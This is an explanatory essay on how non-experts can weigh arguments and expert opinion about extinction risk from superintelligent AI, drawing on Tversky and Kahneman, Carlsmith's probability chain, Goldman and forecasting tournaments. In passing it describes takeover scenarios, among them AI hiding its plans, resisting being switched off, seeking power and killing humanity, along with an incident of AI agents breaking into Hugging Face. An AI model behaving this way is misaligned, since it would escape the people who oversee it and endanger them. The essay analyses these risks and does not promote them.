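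"AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, is a well-known scenario of this kind. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it builds ever more capable models. China steals one, and a leak to the press sets off a political fight. The story has two endings. In one, the AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons, and in the other the company slows down and people keep control. This story is much easier to picture than "AI might escape control", but each added detail lowers the probability that events will happen as told. If a story contains twenty details, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 12% chance. It may still be the best guess available, because other stories with as much detail could be even less likely. And even if half its details turn out wrong, the general worry may be justified.

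A scenario is especially persuasive when it includes a motive. Tversky and Kahneman described a smuggler under police investigation to students and asked them to rank possible findings by probability. One group's list included the finding that he "killed one of his employees", while another group's list added the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". The group given the motive ranked the killing higher, even though the version without it is at least as probable, because it also covers killing for revenge or in self-defence. A story about an AI that hides its plans gains credibility in the same way when it adds that the AI expects its makers to switch it off.

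Yudkowsky warned against this effect long before he co-wrote a book with such a story in the middle. His essay *Conjunction Fallacy* asks readers to think of a favourite futurist and count the details in that person's predictions. He and Soares rightly tell readers that the story of Sable is only one way things could go, but Tversky and Kahneman did not test whether such a warning helps.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible. Someone who can't see how a computer program could hurt anyone can find an example in "AI 2027" or the Sable scenario, but neither shows how likely such harm is.

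One of their experiments suggests a remedy. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the mistake. That fell to 11% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A reader of "AI 2027" could imagine 100 possible futures, count those that end in catastrophe for any reason, and then count those that follow the story. This may work less well, because 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men.

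### Listing the ways it could happen

A story gains credibility from details, and a broad claim can gain it from a list. In 1994 Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, proposed *support theory* to explain why. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

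support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

"Unpacking" a description means replacing it with a list of the ways it could come true. This usually makes it seem more likely, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more prominent. For example, students who separately estimated deaths from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes gave a higher total than students who estimated deaths from natural causes as a whole.

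Suppose a reader gives "AI causes a catastrophe" a support of 1 and "it doesn't" a support of 9, which makes the probability of catastrophe 10%. An author then lists four ways it could happen: an engineered disease, seized weapons, a slow loss of control and misuse by a dictator. If the reader gives each a support of 0.6, the total for catastrophe rises to 2.4 and its probability to 21%. A second author could list ways of avoiding catastrophe, such as early accidents that alarm governments, better training methods and shortages of computer chips. If that raises the support for "it doesn't" from 9 to 15, the probability of catastrophe falls to 14%. The probability can change in both cases even if the reader already knew about every item on the lists.

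People tend to underrate outcomes that can happen in many individually unlikely ways. Tversky and Kahneman's example is the failure of a careful plan, which looks less likely than it should because each thing that could go wrong looks unlikely. Listing the ways can correct this mistake, but it can also make the outcome seem too likely, and it's hard to tell which has happened. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that anyone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many ways and adds them up will get a total that is much too high. In practice, few people do the addition. They say that there are many ways it could happen and let the reader imagine a large total.

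*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists many ways AI could lead to catastrophe. In one, people voluntarily hand decisions to AI because companies that keep slower humans in charge lose to those that don't. In another, the AI takes control in pursuit of its own goals. Extinction could follow immediately or much later. Growiec and Prettner also count accidents and deliberate misuse as risks, and they argue that there is only one way to give an AI the right goals and many ways to get them wrong.

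The number of ways to fail is, on its own, weak evidence of how likely failure is. There are far more ways to crash a plane than to land it safely, yet nearly every flight lands safely because engineers and pilots work to make that outcome likely. Growiec and Prettner have an answer, since they think alignment has to succeed at the first critical attempt, whereas aviation engineers learned from crashes. Their answer raises the dispute about testing weaker systems again, and counting the ways to fail doesn't settle it.

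### Films and other things that come to mind

The *availability* heuristic is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students were asked about seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, and their median answer was 4.7. The second group of words includes every word in the first, but it is easier to think of words by their endings.

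Many people think first of films when the subject is dangerous machines. Even two scientists arguing against the fear, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, called their article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. A reader who has seen a dozen such films can easily picture machines taking over, which should make it seem more likely, but may also dismiss the idea as fiction. Experiments on word endings can't show which effect is stronger.

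Films also replace the argument with a different one, in which the machines tend to be hostile and usually fight people with something like an army. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith notes that an AI might harm people without hating them, because they threatened its objective or competed with it for resources. Its main route to power might be peaceful, such as selling useful services. Finding a robot war absurd or frightening is therefore not evidence for or against his argument.

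A film with a similar plot is weak evidence for or against a scenario, because screenwriters choose events that are exciting, and exciting events can be likely or unlikely. Real incidents also come to mind easily, but they are better evidence, and one changed minds in focus groups. Readers still have to ask what an incident is evidence of. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, is stronger evidence about AI systems' goals than about their power.

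### Which past cases to compare it with

A more careful reader might ask how similar cases turned out. These cases form the *reference class*. An insurer has an obvious one for house fires, but superintelligence has several candidates that lead to very different conclusions.

Readers can compare an unprecedented scenario with past predictions of disaster. In his *Guardian* review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled Malthus on overpopulation, the millennium bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Carlsmith, who is worried about AI, has a similar doubt. The argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions generally turn out wrong, often for reasons that nobody discussed.

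Suppose a reader counts 50 predictions of the end of the world, none of which came true. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for estimating from few cases, adds one to the number of hits and two to the number of cases, which puts the chance that the next prediction comes true at 1 in 52, or about 2%. But a correct prediction of extinction would leave nobody to count it, so any list a living person makes will contain only failures, whether the danger was large or small. Failed predictions of famine or economic collapse are better evidence, because people would have survived to record the correct ones. The millennium bug is a doubtful example of a failed prediction, since programmers spent years repairing software before the date arrived and the warnings may have worked.

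Other people prefer cases in which a more capable group displaced a weaker one, such as Bostrom and Russell's example of humans and gorillas, or the many human societies that lost their land to better-armed ones. Suppose a reader lists twelve such encounters and finds that the weaker side lost control of its future in nine. The same rule then gives humanity a 10 in 14 chance, or 71%, of losing control of its future. That figure assumes somebody builds superintelligence, so a reader who gives that an even chance should halve it to about 36%. But Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and yet have never controlled what happens to mice. Many defeated peoples also survived, so these cases are better evidence for a loss of control than for extinction.

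| Past cases | What usually happened | Why the comparison may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of doom, such as Malthus's | The disaster did not come. | Nobody could have recorded a correct prediction of extinction. |
| Dangers that people played down, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl | The harm was real and people reacted late. | People remember the warnings that came true better than those that did not. |
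| Meetings between a more capable group and a weaker one | The weaker group lost much of its control. | The weaker group did not design the stronger one. |
| Risky technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning | People limited or avoided them. | None of these technologies could work against the people limiting it. |

The last two rows show why a reader has no neutral way to choose a reference class. A reader who compares the arrival of superintelligence with what humans did to gorillas must already think of superintelligence as an agent that could have its own goals, while one who compares it with nuclear power must think of it mainly as a product that governments can regulate. Which of these it is makes up a large part of the dispute, so anyone who picks a reference class has already taken a side. The reader also can't check which class forecasts superintelligence best, because there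 are no cases of it yet.

Using several reference classes at once is more cautious, but the reader still has to choose how to weight them. Weighting the failed predictions (2%) and the displacements (36%) equally gives 19%, while weighting them nine to one in favour of the failed predictions gives about 5%. Shariatmadari seems correct that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". A bad record is a reason to trust someone's word less, but it doesn't show that any step of their argument is flawed.

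People with forecasting experience have no settled way to judge unprecedented scenarios either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared a group concerned about AI with a sceptical group and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's most important questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that would persuade one group would often not persuade the other.

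### Carlsmith's chain

Another approach is to set past cases aside, split the argument into premises, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for an argument about AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Each figure below assumes the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives the running product.

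| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
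| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is correct, and Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the six probabilities can produce a shift that large. Raising each by a fifth, with the last capped at 100%, gives 13.5%, and lowering each by a fifth gives 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

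Others who used the same framework got different answers. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an introductory page by AISafety.info, cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel's estimate of a 0.4% risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. Garfinkel still thinks major efforts to reduce the risk are worthwhile.

The effect of multiplication is easier to see when every step has the same probability. Six steps at 90% each give the conclusion a probability of 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 50% give 1.6%. A reader who finds every step very likely should think the conclusion slightly more likely than not, and a reader who gives every step even odds should think it very unlikely, even without rejecting any step.

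A common criticism of the argument for AI catastrophe is that it needs so many things to be true that it must be improbable. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a version of this criticism in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes the figures in a reply. The reviewer gives a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that people don't shut the systems down after near misses, and 80% that the systems can then kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%. The reviewer still thinks misaligned AI is much more likely than a car crash to kill a given person.

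The criticism weakens a claim of certainty more than it weakens a case for concern. Six steps have a combined probability of about 10% if they average 68% each. But if four uncertain steps remain after somebody builds superintelligence, they would have to average almost 99% each to justify the 95% or more that Yudkowsky and Soares are said to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these are not separate uncertainties, because one fact, such as the weakness of current training methods, makes several steps nearly certain together.

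### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this way of arguing the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his chances were about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. The two remaining stages, at 50% each, implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

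According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a low estimate in August might have been reasonable, because many people were surprised when Trump won. The mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only an even chance at the fifth, even though his success would be evidence that he was stronger than he had looked.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a reader thinks that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail. If control is hard, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each safeguard alone therefore has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three figures gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because once the first safeguard has failed, control is probably hard, and the second has an 82% chance of failing. If both fail,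 the third has an 89% chance. These figures follow from the reader's own beliefs, even though they sound overconfident.

Correlation between the steps is a good objection to multiplying separate estimates. It is less clearly an objection to Carlsmith or Bentham's Bulldog, who both say that each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened. Harms replies that stating this assumption doesn't guarantee that the estimates properly account for it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the Trump case is different, because even if people build misaligned agents without any warning incidents, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. Arithmetic can't settle this disagreement, which is about how much one failure should change the estimated probability of the next.

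Yudkowsky's second objection is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so they understate the probability of each step, and anyone who wants a low answer can add more steps. He offers little evidence of how often this happens. Silver's forecast is only one case, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Because of this worry, Carlsmith redid his calculation with three premises instead of six, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That is mildly reassuring, but he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

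Psychological research does not clearly favour either critics of AI risk or Yudkowsky. According to Tversky and Kahneman, earlier studies found that people usually give a combination of events a higher probability than the product of their own estimates for each event. A critic can say this shows that people overrate the whole story, while Yudkowsky could say that they underrate the parts. The gap is consistent with both explanations, and an event that has never happened has no true frequency against which to check the estimates.

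Multiplication can also make survival look improbable. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Each figure sounds safe, but together they imply a 63% chance of extinction. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", makes a related criticism in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith's premises describe what has to go wrong, and Lifland thinks readers would estimate a higher risk if they asked instead what it would take to reach a safe state. For example, if safety needs four things to go right, and each has a 50% chance given that the previous ones did, the chance of safety is about 6%.

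Carlsmith tried phrasing the premises positively, asking at each step whether things would be fine, and got the same total. But the steps were the same, so this tested the wording more than Lifland's point. Whether to list what must go wrong or what must go right depends mainly on what happens if people do nothing special. The first makes sense if that leads to safety, and the second if it leads to catastrophe. A lay reader is unlikely to notice that an author has made this choice.

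The third objection, that a chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome, is true. Carlsmith says that his figure is a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, though he would add only a percentage point or two for versions that don't fit all six premises. The omission matters more for Bentham's Bulldog, whose review gives misuse of AI by people a separate 8%. If the two risks don't overlap, the total is over 10%, and most of it comes from outside the five steps. Harms also mentions that people might gradually lose influence to AI without any single system seizing power. How much to add for each route is again a judgement, and the post about reverse multiple-stage fallacies applies to anyone who adds too much.

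Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in stages, which goes further than his objections justify, because multiplying probabilities is valid when each one properly takes the earlier steps into account. Jeff Kaufman had used the method to estimate how likely it is that people frozen after death could one day be revived, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had wanted the answer to be high. He still thinks that using such a model makes people consider each step and helps them avoid being too optimistic about plans. In a Facebook discussion of Kaufman's post, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting contest, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This is only an anecdote, but people in that contest found out whether their forecasts were right.

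A reader can also reject a chain of steps without multiplying probabilities, by showing that one necessary step is false. Psychology Today's *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone* divides Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario into five steps and asks four chatbots to assess them. All four picked the same step as the least plausible, that superintelligent computers would eventually want a world without people. Rejecting that step is enough only if the scenario needs it, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require the machines to want people gone. They argue that people could die as a side effect of almost any goal, in the way that a building site destroys an anthill. A reader would have to judge the step again if it were worded that way.

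## How readers without technical training decide which experts to believe

Readers who can't assess every step of the argument can instead ask which experts to trust. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

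Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which experts know the existing evidence and what leading researchers think of it but may be wrong about the main question. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so a reader can only confirm that someone is an expert in the weaker sense on whether one would kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton knows as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, but knowing that is different from knowing what a superintelligence would do.

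### What a reader can learn from a debate

Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if a novice can find out whether it is true, and *esoteric* if only an expert can. A novice can check the claim that AI agents broke into Hugging Face, but not the claim that gradient descent can easily produce a model that sounds friendly without being friendly. Much more of the argument about superintelligence depends on the second claim. Novices also struggle to judge how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, even when they accept the evidence.

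Goldman suggests that a novice who can't check two experts' rebuttals can still compare how fully they answer each other. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other leaves several points unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against confusing full answers with quick, smooth ones, which may only show that someone has practised.

Comparing how well experts answer each other's objections rarely settles who is right about AI, because both sides have answers. Critics objected to the evolution analogy, Yudkowsky and Soares replied in their online supplement, and critics can reply to that. Whoever replied last seems to be winning to a reader who stops there. Yudkowsky has also argued his case for many years, so he would have ready answers whether or not he was right.

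The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change and the rest *superforecasters*, people chosen for their accurate records on short-range questions. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

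Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They think participants more likely looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

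The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts can also be explained without bias, since someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s should give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The overestimates are harder to explain this way, but they show that worried participants misjudged other people's opinions, not that they misjudged AI. Superforecasters who refused to change their estimates could have had the same bias in the other direction. A lay reader is unlikely to learn which of two experts is right by watching them debate for an hour.

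### What agreement among experts is worth

Goldman argues that a reader who counts the experts on each side can go wrong, because a guru with a thousand devoted followers is no more credible than the guru alone. In his account, the strength of an expert's claim as evidence depends on how many times more likely the expert is to make it if it is true than if it is false. A second expert's agreement adds to that evidence only if the second expert would be more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

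Suppose a reader thinks some danger has a 10% chance of being real, and that each expert is twice as likely to warn about it if it is real than if it isn't. One warning raises the probability to 18%, and five independent warnings raise it to 78%. But if the other four experts would have repeated the first one's warning whether or not the danger was real, the probability stays at 18%.

After Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in September 2026, Hinton called it "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Anyone who had already taken account of Hinton's own estimate of 10–20% learned little from his remark. Christiano's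 statement is more informative because he had changed his mind, but people who work on alignment read one another closely, so their views are not independent.

Experts' estimates confirm each other only if they are about the same thing. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both estimates are alarming, but neither confirms the other because they cover different periods and assume different conditions.

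In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed a total of 2,778 AI researchers and asked about extinction in several ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These results are strong evidence that the worry is common in the field. But Goldman thinks the number of experts on each side helps a novice mainly when nearly all of them agree, and by that standard a novice can't use the survey to decide which side to join.

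The 2023 figures are also old for such a fast-moving subject. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Newer surveys use different questions. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this because of dangers other than extinction, or while putting the probability of extinction at 1%.

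The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The team concluded that, for the most part, it was not existential threat. This finding is compatible with the previous survey because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing they consider possible. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. A newspaper could use one survey to report that AI researchers fear extinction and the other to report that they don't.

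### Credentials and knowledge of the right subject

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the same line of work. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilization, while LeCun puts the probability of doom near zero, so readers who judge experts by their prizes will find prizewinners on both sides.

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among established people in a field that someone has mastered its methods and basic facts. A credential is useful only to the extent that those methods help answer the question being asked. A degree in machine learning shows that someone can build and test AI systems, but they may not have studied what a much more capable system would do.

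Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how much AI experts know about the arguments for existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who responded rated their familiarity with several concepts and their agreement with nine statements. One concept was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Only 21% of respondents said they knew it at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

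Field found two clusters of answers. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who thought of AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for control and self-preservation. Lay readers make a similar choice when they compare AI with either nuclear power or a more capable species. Experts may also be choosing between such comparisons rather than deriving their views from technical knowledge.

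The two clusters still overlapped. Although 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if people who were already worried were more likely to learn the terms.

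There are other reasons for caution. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A lay reader who wants an expert in both machine learning and AI risk has fewer people to choose from, and those people have usually chosen careers in AI safety.

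### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Money can bias experts even when they are sincere. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. As he says, novices can often find out about an expert's financial interests more easily than anything else about the expert.

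People often suspect that AI companies gain when the public believes their products are dangerous, unlike drug companies, which gain when people believe their products are safe. A technology that could end the world must be very powerful, and powerful technology attracts investors, customers and attention from governments.

Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the danger of extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. In his account, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding, and the danger of AI becomes further evidence of their genius. Ball doesn't think they are all lying, because they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He mainly objects that reporters assume the people who make the technology must know best, and hardly ask where their claims come from. He quotes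 the linguist Emily Bender's similar concern about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. On this view, arguing about whether the probability is 1% or 10% already accepts too much of the industry's story.

Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an authority on the end of the world. But anyone who calls the warnings marketing has to explain why people give up jobs to issue them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic shortly before Hubinger's post, wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and added that many executives choose milder words in public than in private. His denial is weak evidence, since someone taking part in a stunt would also deny it. Resigning is better evidence because it means giving up a job, though it can also bring fame.

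The warnings are also older than the companies that issue many of them now. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. They did so because some people were already concerned about superintelligence while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. Ball himself notes that the claims aren't new. So the industry didn't invent them, though it may have repeated them because they were useful.

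Many academics who give the same warning have no AI product to sell. Stuart Russell and many of the researchers in the large surveys work at universities. They can still have a stake, because a frightening conclusion can help sell a book or win a grant. Goldman worries most about biases that affect a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating findings to outsiders to attract funding, because then even experts who agree independently of any company may share the distortion. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has founded an AI company, and many machine learning researchers would have more to lose than to gain from strict limits on AI.

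Some companies and their employees have gone beyond warnings and asked for restrictions. In July, Hsiao's *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees and executives wanted an international framework that could deliberately slow the development of advanced AI if risks outpaced human oversight. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". Companies that only wanted to attract investors would probably not ask to be slowed down. A cynic can answer that strict rules protect large companies from new competitors, and that companies risk little by asking for a slowdown that governments may never impose.

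A reader who believes that AI companies' warnings are marketing should give them little or no weight. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its product was dangerous, the warning isn't evidence either way. But that doesn't make the danger any less likely, and the reader still has to judge the argument for it from other evidence.

### What track records show

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence for deciding whom to believe. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly gets predictions like this right, novices can tell that the person knows something they don't, even if they don't understand how the predictions were made.

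Forecasters in the 2022 tournament have now had some of their predictions tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI:

| What AI achieved | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
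| The score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, almost four times what the superforecasters gave it. A reader who had trusted both groups equally about the pace of AI should now trust the experts more, although the experts also forecast poorly, since they gave a low probability to something that happened.

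Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated the progress of green technology, and the experts were further off. For instance, the experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change on these questions, which made them more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about the climate.

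Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that under uncertainty, experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, and that both groups have much the same biases. The tournament results support only part of this. An educated sample of the public scored far worse than the participants, at about the level of their bottom 3%. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which is a good reason not to pick one favourite expert.

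In its forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently take either side. This is weak evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, because there were only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, and the groups' scores were close together. Still, the results don't show who is right about extinction, and nobody can yet cite the tournament to show that better forecasters are more worried or less worried.

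Even a perfect record of forecasting AI progress wouldn't show that someone knows what a superintelligence would want or whether people could stop it. The forecasters in Epoch AI's contest did well and were mostly worried about extinction, but a less worried group that also expected rapid progress might have done just as well.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds about the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026, on another panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Nine months earlier, superforecasters had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 well below what experts did, but by spring 2026 they had closed most of that gap.

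Superforecasters also think AI will probably cause serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly. Experts' views of the danger therefore depend heavily on the pace of progress, and pace is the part of the dispute on which a lay reader can check their records. These figures can't show whether superforecasters and experts have moved closer on extinction since 2022, because they concern much less extreme outcomes.

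### Refusing to be moved by argument

A reader who has tried all five kinds of evidence and is still unsure could decide to ignore persuasive arguments altogether. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2019) defends this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he first published in 2013, long before he helped to write "AI 2027".

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind only after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and chose to believe the professors.

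Alexander's reasoning is the same as Goldman's about followers. If false arguments sound just as convincing to someone as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is not evidence, and that person should keep their previous opinion. Alexander thinks this is the right policy for most people most of the time, because otherwise any fluent politician or swindler could talk them into anything. A reader who is convinced first by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then by a hostile review has some reason to adopt this policy. Such a reader can admit to having no answer to an argument and still rationally not believe its conclusion.

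But the policy works best when the reader has a trustworthy opinion to fall back on. Alexander could rely on archaeologists, who almost all rejected Velikovsky. Professors disagree about superintelligence, and a reader's previous opinion may come from films or a feeling that the idea is too strange to be true. That feeling is a poor guide to what technology will do. For example, a machine winning a gold medal in mathematics sounded unlikely in 2022, even to professional forecasters.

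The reasoning also requires that a reader be completely unable to tell good arguments from bad. If a true argument would instead convince a reader 60% of the time and a false one 50% of the time, finding an argument convincing should raise a probability of 10% to about 12%. That change is small, but several independent arguments could add up, and a reader who can check some of the steps might do considerably better. Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases and reserves the policy for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. Part of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is whether the case for it belongs in that category.

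Alexander also concedes that only people who never learn to ignore arguments can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong and publicize it enough that others start to consider it, although these people are also more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. If everybody followed his policy, a correct warning about an unfamiliar danger would never spread.

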